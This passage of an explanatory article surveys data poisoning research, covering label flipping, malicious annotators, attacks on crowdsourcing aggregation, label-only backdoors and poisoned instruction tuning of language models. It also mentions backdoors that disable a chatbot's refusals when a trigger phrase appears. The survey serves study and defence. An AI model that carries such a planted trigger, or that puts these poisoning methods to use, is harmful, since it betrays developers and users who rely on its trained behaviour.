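# Data poisoning through labels, public data and user feedback

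## What data poisoning is and where attackers can reach training data

Data poisoning means altering the data a machine-learning system learns from so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker adds or edits training examples, and the developer then trains the system on them as usual, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the finished system or change its code. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models. Attackers can insert poisoned data through the labels that paid annotators supply, text and images on public websites, or feedback from people who use a deployed system.

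Research on data poisoning grew out of computer security. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) gave it a general framework in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*. They had network intrusion detectors in mind, which learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. Anyone who can send traffic to such a program can try to mis-train it. They separated causative attacks, which change what the system learns, from exploratory attacks, which only probe it. Data poisoning is a later name for causative attacks. They also sorted attacks by whether the attacker targets one particular input or any input, and by whether the harm is a missed intrusion or so many errors that the operators switch the system off. The first known poisoning attack also dates from 2006, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published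 by the US standards agency NIST. The attack targeted a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms.

### Fitting a model to examples

In supervised learning, the simplest setting, training starts from a set of pairs (x, y). The input x might be an email, and the label y somebody's verdict on it, "spam" or "not spam". The model is a function f with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how far the model's output on one example lies from the label, and it is zero when the two agree. Training is a search for the function that makes the total loss as small as possible:

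f* = argmin Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the sum runs over the whole training set and "argmin" means "the f that gives the smallest value". For a neural network the search goes in small steps. The training program takes a batch of examples, computes in which direction each parameter would have to move to lower the loss on that batch, moves it slightly, and goes on to the next batch.

The formula doesn't depend on where an example came from, so an attacker's example adds a term to the sum just as a clean one does. For example, if the model is a single number and the loss is squared distance, the best fit is the average of the data. If 99 clean values average 10, adding one poisoned value of 1,010 raises the fitted number from 10 to 20. With 9,999 clean values with the same average, the same poisoned value raises it only to 10.1.

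Pretraining, the first and largest training stage of a language model, minimises the same kind of sum, but the labels come from the text itself. Each input is a passage up to some point, and its label is the next token, a word or piece of a word. So anyone who gets their own document into the training data has written both its inputs and its labels.

### From web crawl to deployed assistant

A language model's data passes through several hands, and outsiders can write to it at more than one point.

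Attackers can first reach training data when developers collect it. Developers gather pretraining text mostly from the web, in quantities too large for people to read. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate that a model with 500 billion parameters needs about 11 trillion tokens. They also point out that the contents of many public datasets can change. Some datasets are lists of links that each developer downloads later, so whoever controls a linked address at that time decides what the developer receives from it. Others are periodic snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia, which the public can edit until the snapshot is taken. Developers may filter what they collect, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned documents in a large corpus may be very difficult.

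Pretraining on this text produces a base model that continues passages, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate this with the pipeline of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The developer first fine-tunes the base model on a small set of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices, called preference data, to train a reward model that predicts which answer a person would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well with the reward model.

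Attackers can reach fine-tuning data more through people than through websites. Developers often hire outside contractors to write and rate answers, and an attacker could be among them, as Souly, Rando and colleagues note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They add that there is less research on how feasible this is in practice than on how feasible it is to poison web text. These datasets are far smaller than a pretraining corpus, so each poisoned example makes up a larger share of the data.

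After release, other companies may fine-tune the model again on their own data, which may come from different suppliers. Users can also influence the model's parameters, but only if the operator trains on their conversations or ratings, which creates a feedback loop between the system and its users. Vassilev and colleagues describe Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay as the first real-world poisoning case of this kind.

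### Training on a mixture

Write P for the distribution of the clean data, meaning examples the attacker has not touched, Q for the distribution of the attacker's examples, and ε for the poison rate, the poisoned share of the whole. The developer believes the training set comes from P. In fact it comes from

(1−ε)P + εQ

and training minimises the correspondingly weighted loss, (1−ε) times the average loss on clean data plus ε times the average loss on poison. Statisticians have used this form since the 1960s under the name of the Huber contamination model, a parallel that *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) draws.

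Papers measure the amount of poison differently. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) divides the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean ones. If an attacker adds 10 examples for every 100 clean ones, this ratio is 10%, but ε, the poisoned share of the whole dataset, is 10/110, or about 9.1%. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023), the attacker alters and relabels each clean example with a fixed probability, so the dataset stays the same size. The difference hardly matters at the small rates of most interest. Whether a paper counts examples or tokens can matter a great deal, because poisoned documents may be much longer or shorter than clean ones.

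An old result by Kearns and Li, which Barreno and colleagues describe as the earliest theory they know of, sets a worst-case limit on ε, the attacker's share of the training data. To keep a learner's error below some level e, ε must in general stay under e/(1+e). A developer who wants at most 10% errors therefore has no general guarantee once the poison rate reaches about 9.1%. Few attackers could supply that much of a web-scale corpus, but the bound concerns errors over all inputs, so it doesn't rule out a smaller attack that causes errors on only a few.

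Suppose an attacker wrote 1,000 of the million examples in a training set, and each contains a rare phrase that appears in only 10 clean examples. The poison rate is 0.1%, but 1,000 of the 1,010 examples with the phrase, or 99%, are poisoned. In general, the poisoned share of the data at an input x is εq(x) / ((1−ε)p(x) + εq(x)), where ε is the poison rate and p and q are the densities of the clean distribution P and the poison distribution Q. Where clean data is almost absent, this share is close to one even if ε is tiny. A model flexible enough to treat those inputs separately has little except poisoned data to fit there.

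This is also why the poison rate and the poison count, the absolute number of poisoned examples, can lead to different conclusions as datasets grow. Barreno and colleagues analysed a detector that computes the average of past traffic, accepts everything within a fixed radius of that average, and retrains on whatever it accepted. The attacker places points at the edge of the accepted region to move the centre towards an intrusion they want accepted. If the detector starts with N clean points, shifting the centre by D radii takes at least N(e^D − 1) attack points, where e is the base of natural logarithms. A shift of one radius needs about 1,700 attack points against a thousand clean ones and 1.7 million against a million. Because the number of attack points needed grows in proportion to the clean data, the rate is the right measure here, and adding clean data protects the detector.

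A planted association with a rare phrase need not follow that rule. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on language models of very different sizes, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for their smallest model and 0.00016% for their largest. Earlier work had typically assumed a fixed percentage of poisoned data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. It is useful to ask for both the count and the percentage, because a reader with only the percentage would think the attack out of reach for most people, and a reader with only the count might not notice how much clean data surrounded the poisoned documents.

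### Three aims

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes an attacker's goal in terms of the inputs the model should get wrong and the inputs on which its behavior should not change.

In general degradation, which the security literature calls an availability attack, the attacker wants the model to make errors everywhere. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made the SpamBayes filter useless with access to 1% of its training messages. They used spam full of words that occur in legitimate mail, so the filter learned to treat ordinary vocabulary as evidence of spam and blocked mail that people wanted.

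A targeted error affects one input, or a few, that the attacker chose in advance. Nelson and colleagues also demonstrated this kind of error, using focused attacks that kept a victim from receiving specific messages.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues credit BadNets, a 2017 attack by Gu and colleagues, as the first of its kind. Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. The trained classifier then put images with the patch into that class. The attacker wants the model to behave normally on inputs without the trigger. With a language model, the trigger can be a phrase, and the behaviour can range from producing gibberish to complying with requests the model would otherwise refuse.

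Some of these aims are harder to reach than others. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* treats general degradation as strictly harder than the other two and reports that standard training of large models resists it well. SpamBayes is a simple statistical filter, so its 1% figure is not a reliable guide to deep networks. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* studies an attacker who chooses the exact parameters that training should produce, and derives a threshold share of poisoned data below which the attack fails. General degradation is also the easiest to notice, because it lowers the usual accuracy measurements, which a good backdoor leaves unchanged.

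Researchers therefore measure backdoors with the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger meant to make a model switch from English to German, and the attack success rate was the percentage of outputs after the trigger that switched. This number can mislead by itself, since a model that always wrote German would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore also reported clean accuracy, the percentage of outputs without the trigger in which the model stayed in its language, and near-trigger accuracy, the same percentage for phrases that only resemble the trigger.

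### Attacks that leave the model unchanged

Prompt injection is easy to confuse with poisoning. A language model receives its developer's instructions and any outside text through the same channel, so an attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that an assistant may follow when it reads them. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection when the text comes from a third party rather than the user. Prompt injection changes one answer or action but leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

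The same holds for pages planted for retrieval. Many assistants look up documents when a user asks a question and give them to the model with the question. An attacker who gets a false document into that collection can change the answer. The literature often calls this "knowledge base poisoning", which is confusing, because Vassilev and colleagues classify it as indirect prompt injection.

A practical way to tell a retrieval attack from training-data poisoning is to delete the planted page. A retrieval attack ends because the assistant can no longer find the page. If the model has trained on the page, the effect remains, and only further training or retraining from scratch can remove it. The same page can be used in both attacks if an assistant retrieves it this week and a crawler collects it for a later training set.

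### What the attacker knows and controls

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are close to those Barreno and colleagues describe: an availability breakdown, an integrity violation (the system produces what the attacker wants) and a privacy compromise. For generative systems, the taxonomy also includes misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around restrictions the owner has placed on the system, for example through a backdoor that switches off a chatbot's refusals.

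The capabilities mark out data poisoning more sharply than the goals do.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Relation to data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or modify some training examples | Every data poisoning attack needs it |
| Label limit | Choose inputs but not their labels | A restriction; attacks under it go by the name "clean-label" |
| Testing data control | Alter inputs to the finished model | A backdoor attack needs this as well, to present the trigger |
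| Model control | Change the parameters directly | Model poisoning, a separate category |
| Source code control | Alter the training program | Can plant a backdoor by another route |
| Query access | Send inputs and read the outputs | Enough for direct prompting attacks |
| Resource control | Edit documents the system reads in use | Indirect prompt injection and planted retrieval pages |

Attackers can sometimes supply training data without controlling its labels. For example, they can submit files to a malware-scanning service, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods decide the labels. Clean-label backdoors, which work without control of the labels, typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors whose author also sets the labels.

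An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the training data and the model's design and settings, to black-box, where they know little or nothing, with gray-box cases in between. Published attacks assume very different levels of knowledge. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, on an older type of classifier, assumes an attacker who knows the learning algorithm and the training data. The paper acknowledges that knowing the data is generally unrealistic and presents its result as a worst-case analysis, though a real attacker might use similar data from the same source instead. Carlini and colleagues assume someone with little money or skill who knows only the published list of web addresses, can change the content at a few of them, and cannot control the captions attached to the images. The well-informed attacker is a harder test for a defence, but the attacker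 with the list of addresses is a better guide to who could poison a real system.

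## Changed labels and malicious annotators

Annotators, who are paid to label examples or rate model answers, can usually change only the labels. Label flipping means changing a training example's label without changing the example. The harm depends heavily on which labels the attacker flips, and deliberately chosen flips usually do more damage than the same number of random mistakes.

### Random mistakes and chosen ones

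A simple classifier can sort points on a line into two classes, A and B, by putting the boundary midway between the average positions of the two classes in its training data. With ten A points at 0 and ten B points at 10, the boundary lies at 5. If an attacker relabels three of the B points as A, class A has 13 points, and their average is 30/13, or about 2.31. The B average stays at 10, so the boundary moves to about 6.15. The classifier will then misclassify any new B point between 5 and 6.15 as A.

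If the attacker flips three labels in each direction instead, the averages become 3 and 7, and the boundary stays at 5. Six wrong labels can therefore move the boundary less than three do. Careless mistakes also tend to go in both directions. When three of the twenty labels flip at random, there is a 79% chance that they include both As and Bs, in which case the boundary moves by only about 0.35.

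The same cancelling happens in larger datasets. If the two labels are coded as +1 and −1, and each label flips independently with probability r, the average label at any input is (1−2r) times the true one. At r = 0.2, the average for a true label of +1 shrinks to 0.6. The average keeps the correct sign for every r below one half, so the pattern remains correct, though the learner needs more data to see it. Angluin and Laird introduced this model of random label noise in the 1980s. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers can modify many efficient learning algorithms to reach any desired accuracy under such noise, as long as the rate stays clearly below one half.

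An attacker can concentrate the errors on one kind of example instead of spreading them evenly. If 1% of the emails in a training set mention a certain company, flipping all of their labels changes only 1% of the labels in the set but makes every label on emails mentioning that company wrong. Collecting more data would only reinforce the error if the new labels were corrupted in the same way.

### Searching for the most harmful flips

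Formally, the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem wrapped around another. Write zᵢ = 1 if the attacker flips label i and zᵢ = 0 if not, and write y′ᵢ for the label that results. The attacker looks for the z that gives

max Σ ℓ(f_z(x), y), summed over correctly labelled test examples,

where f_z = argmin Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), y′ᵢ), summed over the training set,

and Σ cᵢzᵢ ≤ C.

In the first line, the attacker chooses which labels to flip to make the trained classifier do as badly as possible. The second line is the developer's ordinary training on the changed labels. In the third line, cᵢ is the cost or risk of flipping label i, and C is the attacker's budget. If every cᵢ is 1, C is the maximum number of labels the attacker can flip.

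The attacker can't judge label flips one at a time, because each flip may change the classifier and therefore how useful the other flips are. In principle, the attacker would have to train a new model for every combination of flips.

Early work on this problem used support vector machines, which look for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes while tolerating some points on the wrong side. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) was a preliminary study of how well these classifiers withstand hostile labels. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), Xiao, Xiao and Eckert wrote down the nested problem above, with an extra term in the inner line that favours simpler classifiers. They first tried to solve it exactly for 20 flips among 300 training examples, which meant checking about 7 × 10³⁰ combinations.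 They stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation.

They then designed a shortcut called ALFA, which searches for labels that fit the original classifier badly but that a new classifier could fit well. A developer who trains on such labels gets a classifier that has a low training loss but is far from the correct one. ALFA alternates between two easier problems, training a classifier on fixed labels and picking better labels for a fixed classifier. It usually converged within 5 to 10 rounds, and took about three seconds for 300 examples.

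Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with three simpler strategies. The first flipped labels at random. The second flipped the labels of the examples nearest the classifier's boundary, like a careless annotator who gets hard cases wrong. The third flipped the labels of the examples furthest from the boundary, like a malicious annotator who deliberately mislabels easy cases. The researchers generated points in two kinds of pattern and flipped 20 of the 100 training labels. The table gives the error rates on 800 test points. A linear classifier draws a straight boundary, and an RBF classifier can draw a curved one.

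| Pattern and classifier | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pattern, linear classifier | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Linear pattern, RBF classifier | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Parabolic pattern, linear classifier | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabolic pattern, RBF classifier | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

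With two equally common classes, guessing would give a 50% error rate. Flipping twenty labels at random added 0.1 to 5.3 percentage points of error, while flipping twenty labels chosen by ALFA added 20 to 36 points.

The advantage was less uniform on real data. Xiao and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples from each of ten public datasets and measured what share of the labels they had to flip before a classifier did no better than guessing. For the RBF classifier, ALFA needed between 2.2% and 22.3% of the labels, depending on the dataset, and random flips needed between 6.6% and 41.8%. For the linear classifier the gap was often smaller. On one dataset of DNA sequences, random flips reached 50% error with slightly fewer changes than ALFA (42.5% against 44.2%), and on several others the simple strategy of mislabelling the easiest cases beat ALFA. ALFA solves a relaxed version of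 the problem, so it is not guaranteed to find the best flips.

Xiao and colleagues also varied the size of the training set. For the linear classifier, the required share of flipped labels stayed roughly constant between 100 and 300 examples, so the number of flips rose in proportion to the data. For the RBF classifier, the share rose, from 1.4% to 3.9% on one dataset. More clean data helped the defender in these experiments. But the training sets were tiny by present standards, and the attacker knew all the data and the training method, so the percentages are weak evidence about modern networks.

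The comparison with random noise generalizes better. Biggio and colleagues had proposed a version of the support vector machine that corrects for label noise. Xiao and colleagues found that it withstood random label flips, but ALFA still degraded its performance badly. A developer who has tested a system only against random label errors doesn't know how it will behave under errors chosen by an attacker.

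### What no learner can withstand

Experiments of this kind test particular classifiers, but Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, prove a limit on the share of malicious examples that holds for any learning method. The limit is e/(1+e), where e is the error the developer is willing to accept. Their proof constructs two situations that the learner can't tell apart.

Suppose a spam filter receives four kinds of email. Everyone agrees that the first is spam and the second is legitimate. One of the other two, u and w, is spam and the other is legitimate, but which is which is disputed. Whichever is spam makes up 10% of all spam, and the other makes up 10% of all legitimate mail.

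If u is the real spam, the attacker uses every corrupted spam example to present a w as spam, and every corrupted legitimate example to present a u as legitimate. With a malicious share of 1/11, w makes up about 9.1% of the spam examples. The clean examples contribute u at a rate of 10/11 × 10%, which is also about 9.1%, so the learner sees u and w equally often among the spam. If w is the real spam, the attacker swaps the roles, and the training data look exactly the same. Whatever the learner decides about u and w, its error will be at least 10% on one of the classes in one of the two situations.

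More data doesn't help, because both situations keep producing the same data. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* shows that learning takes many examples even just below the limit. If the malicious share is a small distance Δ below it, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to e/Δ², so halving Δ roughly quadruples this part of the requirement.

Kearns and Li's proof assumes a very strong attacker, who has unlimited computing power, knows the correct answer and the learner's internal state, and can replace the whole example rather than just its label. It also requires the learner to succeed on every possible distribution of data, including the difficult one used in the proof. A developer whose data contain no disputed group of that size may do better than the limit suggests.

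They give a more encouraging result for a broad range of problems. A learner that finds the rule with nearly the fewest disagreements with a large enough sample keeps its error below e as long as the malicious share is under e/4. For a target of 10% error, that limit is 2.5%. Finding such a rule can take impractically long, though. They also show that a learner tolerates far fewer malicious examples if it is trained on only one class. For example, if the rule requires several yes-or-no features to be present together, with 100 features to choose from, a learner trained only on positive examples can tolerate less than about 0.1% malicious examples for the same 10% target.

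Unlike the attacker in Kearns and Li's main model, an annotator can't replace the email. But someone who edits the labels of a finished dataset can choose which examples to corrupt, an advantage that model doesn't include. If the disputed emails make up 10% of the data, flipping half of their labels leaves no evidence about which kind is spam. That takes only 5% of all labels, well under the 9.1% in Kearns and Li's model.

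Blanc and colleagues compare two models of data corruption. In "malicious noise", chance decides which examples the attacker may corrupt, while in "nasty noise" the attacker chooses them after seeing the whole dataset. They prove that the two are essentially equally hard to withstand at the same rate for efficient algorithms that must work on every distribution. If the distribution is fixed in advance, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they construct, for any factor, a learning problem for which an efficient algorithm tolerates that many times more malicious noise than nasty noise.

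They built those problems for the proof, and such a ratio is unlikely in an ordinary labelling project. For algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs (the same input with both labels), the difference is at most about a factor of two. Still, the result is a reason to care how a labelling company distributes its work. An annotator who receives items at random is closer to the malicious model, while one who can browse the dataset and pick tasks is closer to the nasty one.

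### Planting a backdoor with labels alone

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) points out that researchers had considered models trained on clean images safe from backdoors. A backdoor seemed to require control of the inputs, because the BadNets attack relied on patches in the training images, which an attacker who controls only the labels can't add.

Jha and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only labels, without altering any images. Their method, FLIP, corrupted 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. This amounted to about 1,000 of the 50,000 training labels. The resulting backdoor had an attack success rate of 99.4%, and accuracy on clean test images fell by 1.8%. They demonstrated FLIP on three image datasets and four network designs.

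As a simplified example, suppose the trigger is a bright top-left corner. Some ordinary photographs already have one because of a window or a patch of sky. If the attacker relabels enough of these as "truck", the network can learn that a bright corner is evidence for a truck. After training, the attacker can brighten that corner in any picture to make the network more likely to classify it as a truck.

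The trigger doesn't have to appear visibly in any training image. In a linear model, which scores an image x by w·x for some list of weights w, changing the label of image xᵢ by an amount δᵢ shifts the weights after one training step in proportion to δᵢxᵢ. The model's response to a trigger pattern t therefore shifts in proportion to

Σ δᵢ(xᵢ·t)

where xᵢ·t measures how much image i happens to resemble the trigger. Each resemblance may be far too faint for a person to notice. By choosing the right images to relabel, the attacker can still make a thousand faint resemblances add up, while the effects on ordinary images mostly cancel.

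Deep networks aren't linear, so Jha and colleagues need a more elaborate way to choose the labels. They adapt trajectory matching, an existing technique for compressing a large training set into a small one. The attacker trains a model with an ordinary backdoor and records how its parameters change during training, then looks for labels on clean images that would push a new model's parameters along a similar path.

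The attacker has to pick particular images, which limits who could carry out the attack. A crowd worker who receives a random 1% of CIFAR-10 sees 500 images, half as many as the attack relabelled, and doesn't choose any of them. A contractor who labels the whole dataset is in a much better position, and so is whoever controls the larger model in knowledge distillation, where a developer trains a small model on labels that a larger one produces. Jha and colleagues name both crowdsourcing and distillation as settings where the label supplier might be malicious.

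Checking the labels by hand may not reveal an attack. If a trusted employee rechecks 500 of the 50,000 images at random, they can expect to find about 10 of the 1,000 flipped labels, and this 2% error rate could be mistaken for ordinary carelessness. How to audit labels for this kind of backdoor is a current research question and the subject of *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026).

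### Several labels for each item

Developers who buy labels from a crowd expect mistakes, and they commonly ask several people to label the same item and take the majority answer. This also gives some protection against sabotage. Suppose each item gets three labels, a share p of all labels comes from hostile workers, and the hostile labels fall on items independently. Honest workers make no mistakes. The attacker wins an item if at least two of its three labels are hostile, which happens with probability

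3p²(1−p) + p³.

If each label independently has probability p of being hostile, the chance that most of an item's three labels are hostile is 2.8% at p = 0.1 and 21.6% at p = 0.3. With five labels per item, those chances drop to 0.9% and 16.3%. Extra labels therefore reduce the risk by a much larger proportion when hostile workers are rare. If p is above 0.5, extra labels help the attacker.

Honest mistakes make the attacker's job easier. Suppose honest workers choosing between two labels are wrong 10% of the time. With no hostile workers, the majority vote of three workers is wrong on 2.8% of items. If 10% of the labels come from hostile workers who always choose the wrong one, each label is wrong with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the majority is wrong on 9.5% of items.

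The formula holds only if hostile labels are distributed independently, and attackers who cooperate can avoid that. If 1,000 items get three labels each and p = 0.1, hostile workers supply 300 of the 3,000 labels. When those labels are scattered at random, they form a majority on about 28 items. If the workers can arrange to label the same items, they need only two labels per item and can control 150. At p = 0.3, coordination raises the number from 216 to 450. It also lets the attackers choose which items to mislabel.

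One person with several accounts can do the same without accomplices. A platform may require three different accounts to label each item, but one person could control all three. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey, attributes the weakness of crowd-sensing systems, where many people or devices report measurements, to this lack of control over workers' identities. Random assignment makes it harder to get several accounts assigned to the same item, and stricter identity checks make extra accounts harder to obtain.

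As another common precaution, developers mix in test questions whose answers they already know and remove workers who get too many wrong. If a worker lies on a random share s of all items and can't recognise the test questions, the probability that they answer g test questions without lying on any of them is (1−s)ᵍ. For 20 test questions, this probability is less than one in a million if the worker lies on half of all items, but 36% if they lie on 5%.

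A worker who lies about only one topic may never fail a test question. If they mislabel emails from a single company and no test question contains such an email, their record looks as good as an honest worker's. The developer can catch this attacker with test questions only by guessing the topic. Workers with several accounts could also compare the questions each account receives and identify likely test questions by their repetition.

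### Estimating who is reliable

Majority vote counts every worker equally. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 gives more weight to workers who seem reliable, and it doesn't need any known answers. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes it for items with two possible labels, 0 and 1. Each worker k has two unknown probabilities: αₖ, of answering 1 when the truth is 1, and βₖ, of answering 0 when the truth is 0. The method alternates between two steps.

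The method first holds the reliabilities fixed and works out how likely each item is to be a 1. It starts from the overall odds of a 1 and multiplies them by αₖ/(1−βₖ) for every worker k who answered 1 and by (1−αₖ)/βₖ for every worker k who answered 0. Then it holds these probabilities fixed and updates the reliabilities. The new αₖ is the share of probable 1s that worker k labelled 1, and the new βₖ is the share of probable 0s that worker k labelled 0. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

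For example, suppose the labels 0 and 1 are equally common. One worker, who is right 90% of the time on both labels, answers 1. Two others, who are each right 60% of the time, answer 0. The odds of a 1 are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, so the method gives the item an 80% chance of being a 1, even though most of the workers answered 0.

Weighting answers by each worker's estimated reliability deals well with crude sabotage. A worker who disagrees with everyone soon gets a low estimate. If it falls to 10%, their answer of 1 counts as evidence for a 0, so even consistently wrong answers help the developer find the correct label. A worker who answers at random gets an estimate near 50%, and their answers carry hardly any weight.

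Without known answers, though, the method can only estimate a worker's reliability from agreement with the other workers. A large enough group of accounts that agree with each other can look like the reliable ones. A worker with a good record also has more influence over the next item than under majority vote, which gives an attacker a reason to build one first.

### Earning trust before lying

Miao and colleagues designed an attack based on that incentive. Their hostile workers agree with the honest ones on items where they are unlikely to change the result, and lie only on items where they can.

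Suppose honest workers are right 80% of the time, and two hostile workers have earned estimates of 90% by answering easy items correctly. On a target item, the two hostile workers vote against three honest ones. Each honest vote multiplies the odds of the honest answer by 4, for a combined factor of 64. Each hostile vote multiplies the odds of the false answer by 9, for a combined factor of 81. The method therefore gives the false answer a probability of 56%, although a majority vote would have chosen the honest one. When it next updates its reliability estimates, it gives the hostile workers more credit for this item than the honest workers.

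To plan the attack, Miao and colleagues maximise

(number of items whose result changes) + λ × (sum of the hostile workers' estimated α and β).

A large λ makes the hostile workers cautious, and a small one makes them sacrifice more of their reputation to change more results. This is again a nested problem. The attacker proposes labels, the Dawid-Skene method produces estimates from them, and the attacker adjusts the labels in response. Because a result either changes or doesn't, the attack replaces the count of changed results with a smooth approximation, which shows whether a small adjustment brings an item closer to being overturned. The attack was tested on real crowdsourcing datasets.

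For this plan, Miao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the aggregation method and every label from the honest workers. They defend this as a worst case and suggest that an attacker could eavesdrop on the platform's communications. An ordinary annotator would have to guess which items are close, which makes the attack less precise, but the basic strategy of being honest about easy items and lying about a few ambiguous ones needs very little knowledge.

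In some later work, the attacker has less information. The 2022 survey describes an attack by Li and colleagues on a system called TruthFinder, in which the hostile workers see only their own measurements and the system's announced results. They use reinforcement learning to improve from one attempt to the next. Their reward kept growing over repeated attempts and exceeded that of two baseline attacks. *Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) also tests disguised workers on a real crowd-sensing system and reports that the attack performed well.

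The same weakness appears when workers give numbers instead of categories. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attacked two methods that combine numerical ratings. One of them, CRH, takes a weighted average of the ratings for each item and then gives each worker the weight

log(total squared distance of all workers' ratings from the averages / squared distance of this worker's ratings).

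It alternates between estimating averages and weights, much as Dawid and Skene's method alternates between labels and reliabilities. If the workers' distances from the consensus total 1,000, a worker with a distance of 100 gets a weight of 2.3, and one with a distance of 10 gets twice that, 4.6. The other method, GTM, estimates a variance for each worker and gives more weight to those with a small variance.

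In one experiment by Fang and colleagues, 38 workers rated the sentiment of 700 documents on a scale from −100 to 100, with 10 ratings per document. Fang and colleagues added hostile workers and chose their ratings to move the results for selected documents as far as possible from their original values. When 10% of the workers were hostile, the average estimation error under CRH rose to 93.69. They measured distance by its square, so this probably means a typical shift of about 10 points on the 200-point scale.

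The 10% figure also understates the attacker's share of the ratings on targeted documents. Fang and colleagues' formula translates it to four hostile workers alongside the 38 honest ones. Each document has only 10 honest ratings, but all four hostile workers rate every target, so they supply 4 of its 14 ratings, or 29%. A developer who monitors the share of suspicious accounts across a whole project could miss how concentrated they are on a few items.

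### Countermeasures and real workers

Fang and colleagues propose two defences and report that both substantially reduce the errors. The first divides the workers who rated an item into groups, computes a weighted average within each group and takes the median of those averages. Making an outlying value more extreme doesn't change the median, so the attacker has to corrupt about half the groups to control the result.

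Smaller groups limit how much each hostile worker can spoil, but they are worse at averaging out honest mistakes. If 14 ratings are split into seven pairs, four hostile workers in separate pairs spoil four of the seven pairs, which is a majority. If each rating forms its own group, the same four workers spoil only four of 14 groups.

Their second defence estimates how much each worker influences the final values and removes the workers who look malicious before computing the result. It targets influence because a worker without any does no harm. But a developer who removes influential workers might also lose an honest expert who disagrees with a careless majority.

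*Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning* (Tahmasebian et al.) classifies the possible attacks and compares how different aggregation methods perform under them. The attacks include ones where workers answer some tasks reliably as a disguise and lie on others. A developer choosing an aggregation method would learn little about these attackers from a comparison against workers who answer at random, because random answers are the easiest kind of sabotage to discount.

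In the attacks on Dawid-Skene and CRH, the researchers supplied the hostile workers, so the results show how much a saboteur could achieve but not how often annotators try. *Man vs. Machine* provides direct evidence that some people accept malicious work for pay, though the work it studied didn't involve sabotaging training labels. Websites had recruited workers on Weibo, a Chinese social network, to carry out malicious campaigns for paying customers. Classifiers could detect these workers with 95% to 99% accuracy, but were highly vulnerable when workers changed their behaviour or when the recruiting sites' administrators tampered with the training data.

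## Poisoned instructions and preference ratings for language models

Contractors who supply post-training data write example answers for supervised fine-tuning and compare pairs of answers for preference training. Those who write answers have more freedom to do harm, because the model learns to produce whatever they write. For preference training, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* that the most realistic attacker is a contractor who can change only the rating.

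Developers also build instruction datasets from public collections and from answers that other models generate, as *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes. Some of these collections accept examples from anyone.

Post-training datasets can be small enough for one person to supply a noticeable share. Anthropic's published set of harmlessness comparisons, which several experiments on poisoned ratings use, has 42,537 entries. At 30 comparisons an hour, one contractor could supply 0.5% of that set in about seven hours.

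Post-training data also teaches general habits. Developers train a model on a limited number of tasks and want it to follow instructions for tasks it has never seen. A habit learned from poisoned data can spread to new tasks in the same way.

### A hundred poisoned examples

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, measured how poisoning spreads to other tasks. They fine-tuned versions of T5, an older Google language model, on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets for judging whether a text was positive or negative, or whether it was toxic. They poisoned five of the datasets by adding negative texts that mentioned a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", and were labeled positive. They then inserted the phrase into negative texts from thirteen other tasks and counted how often the model called them positive.

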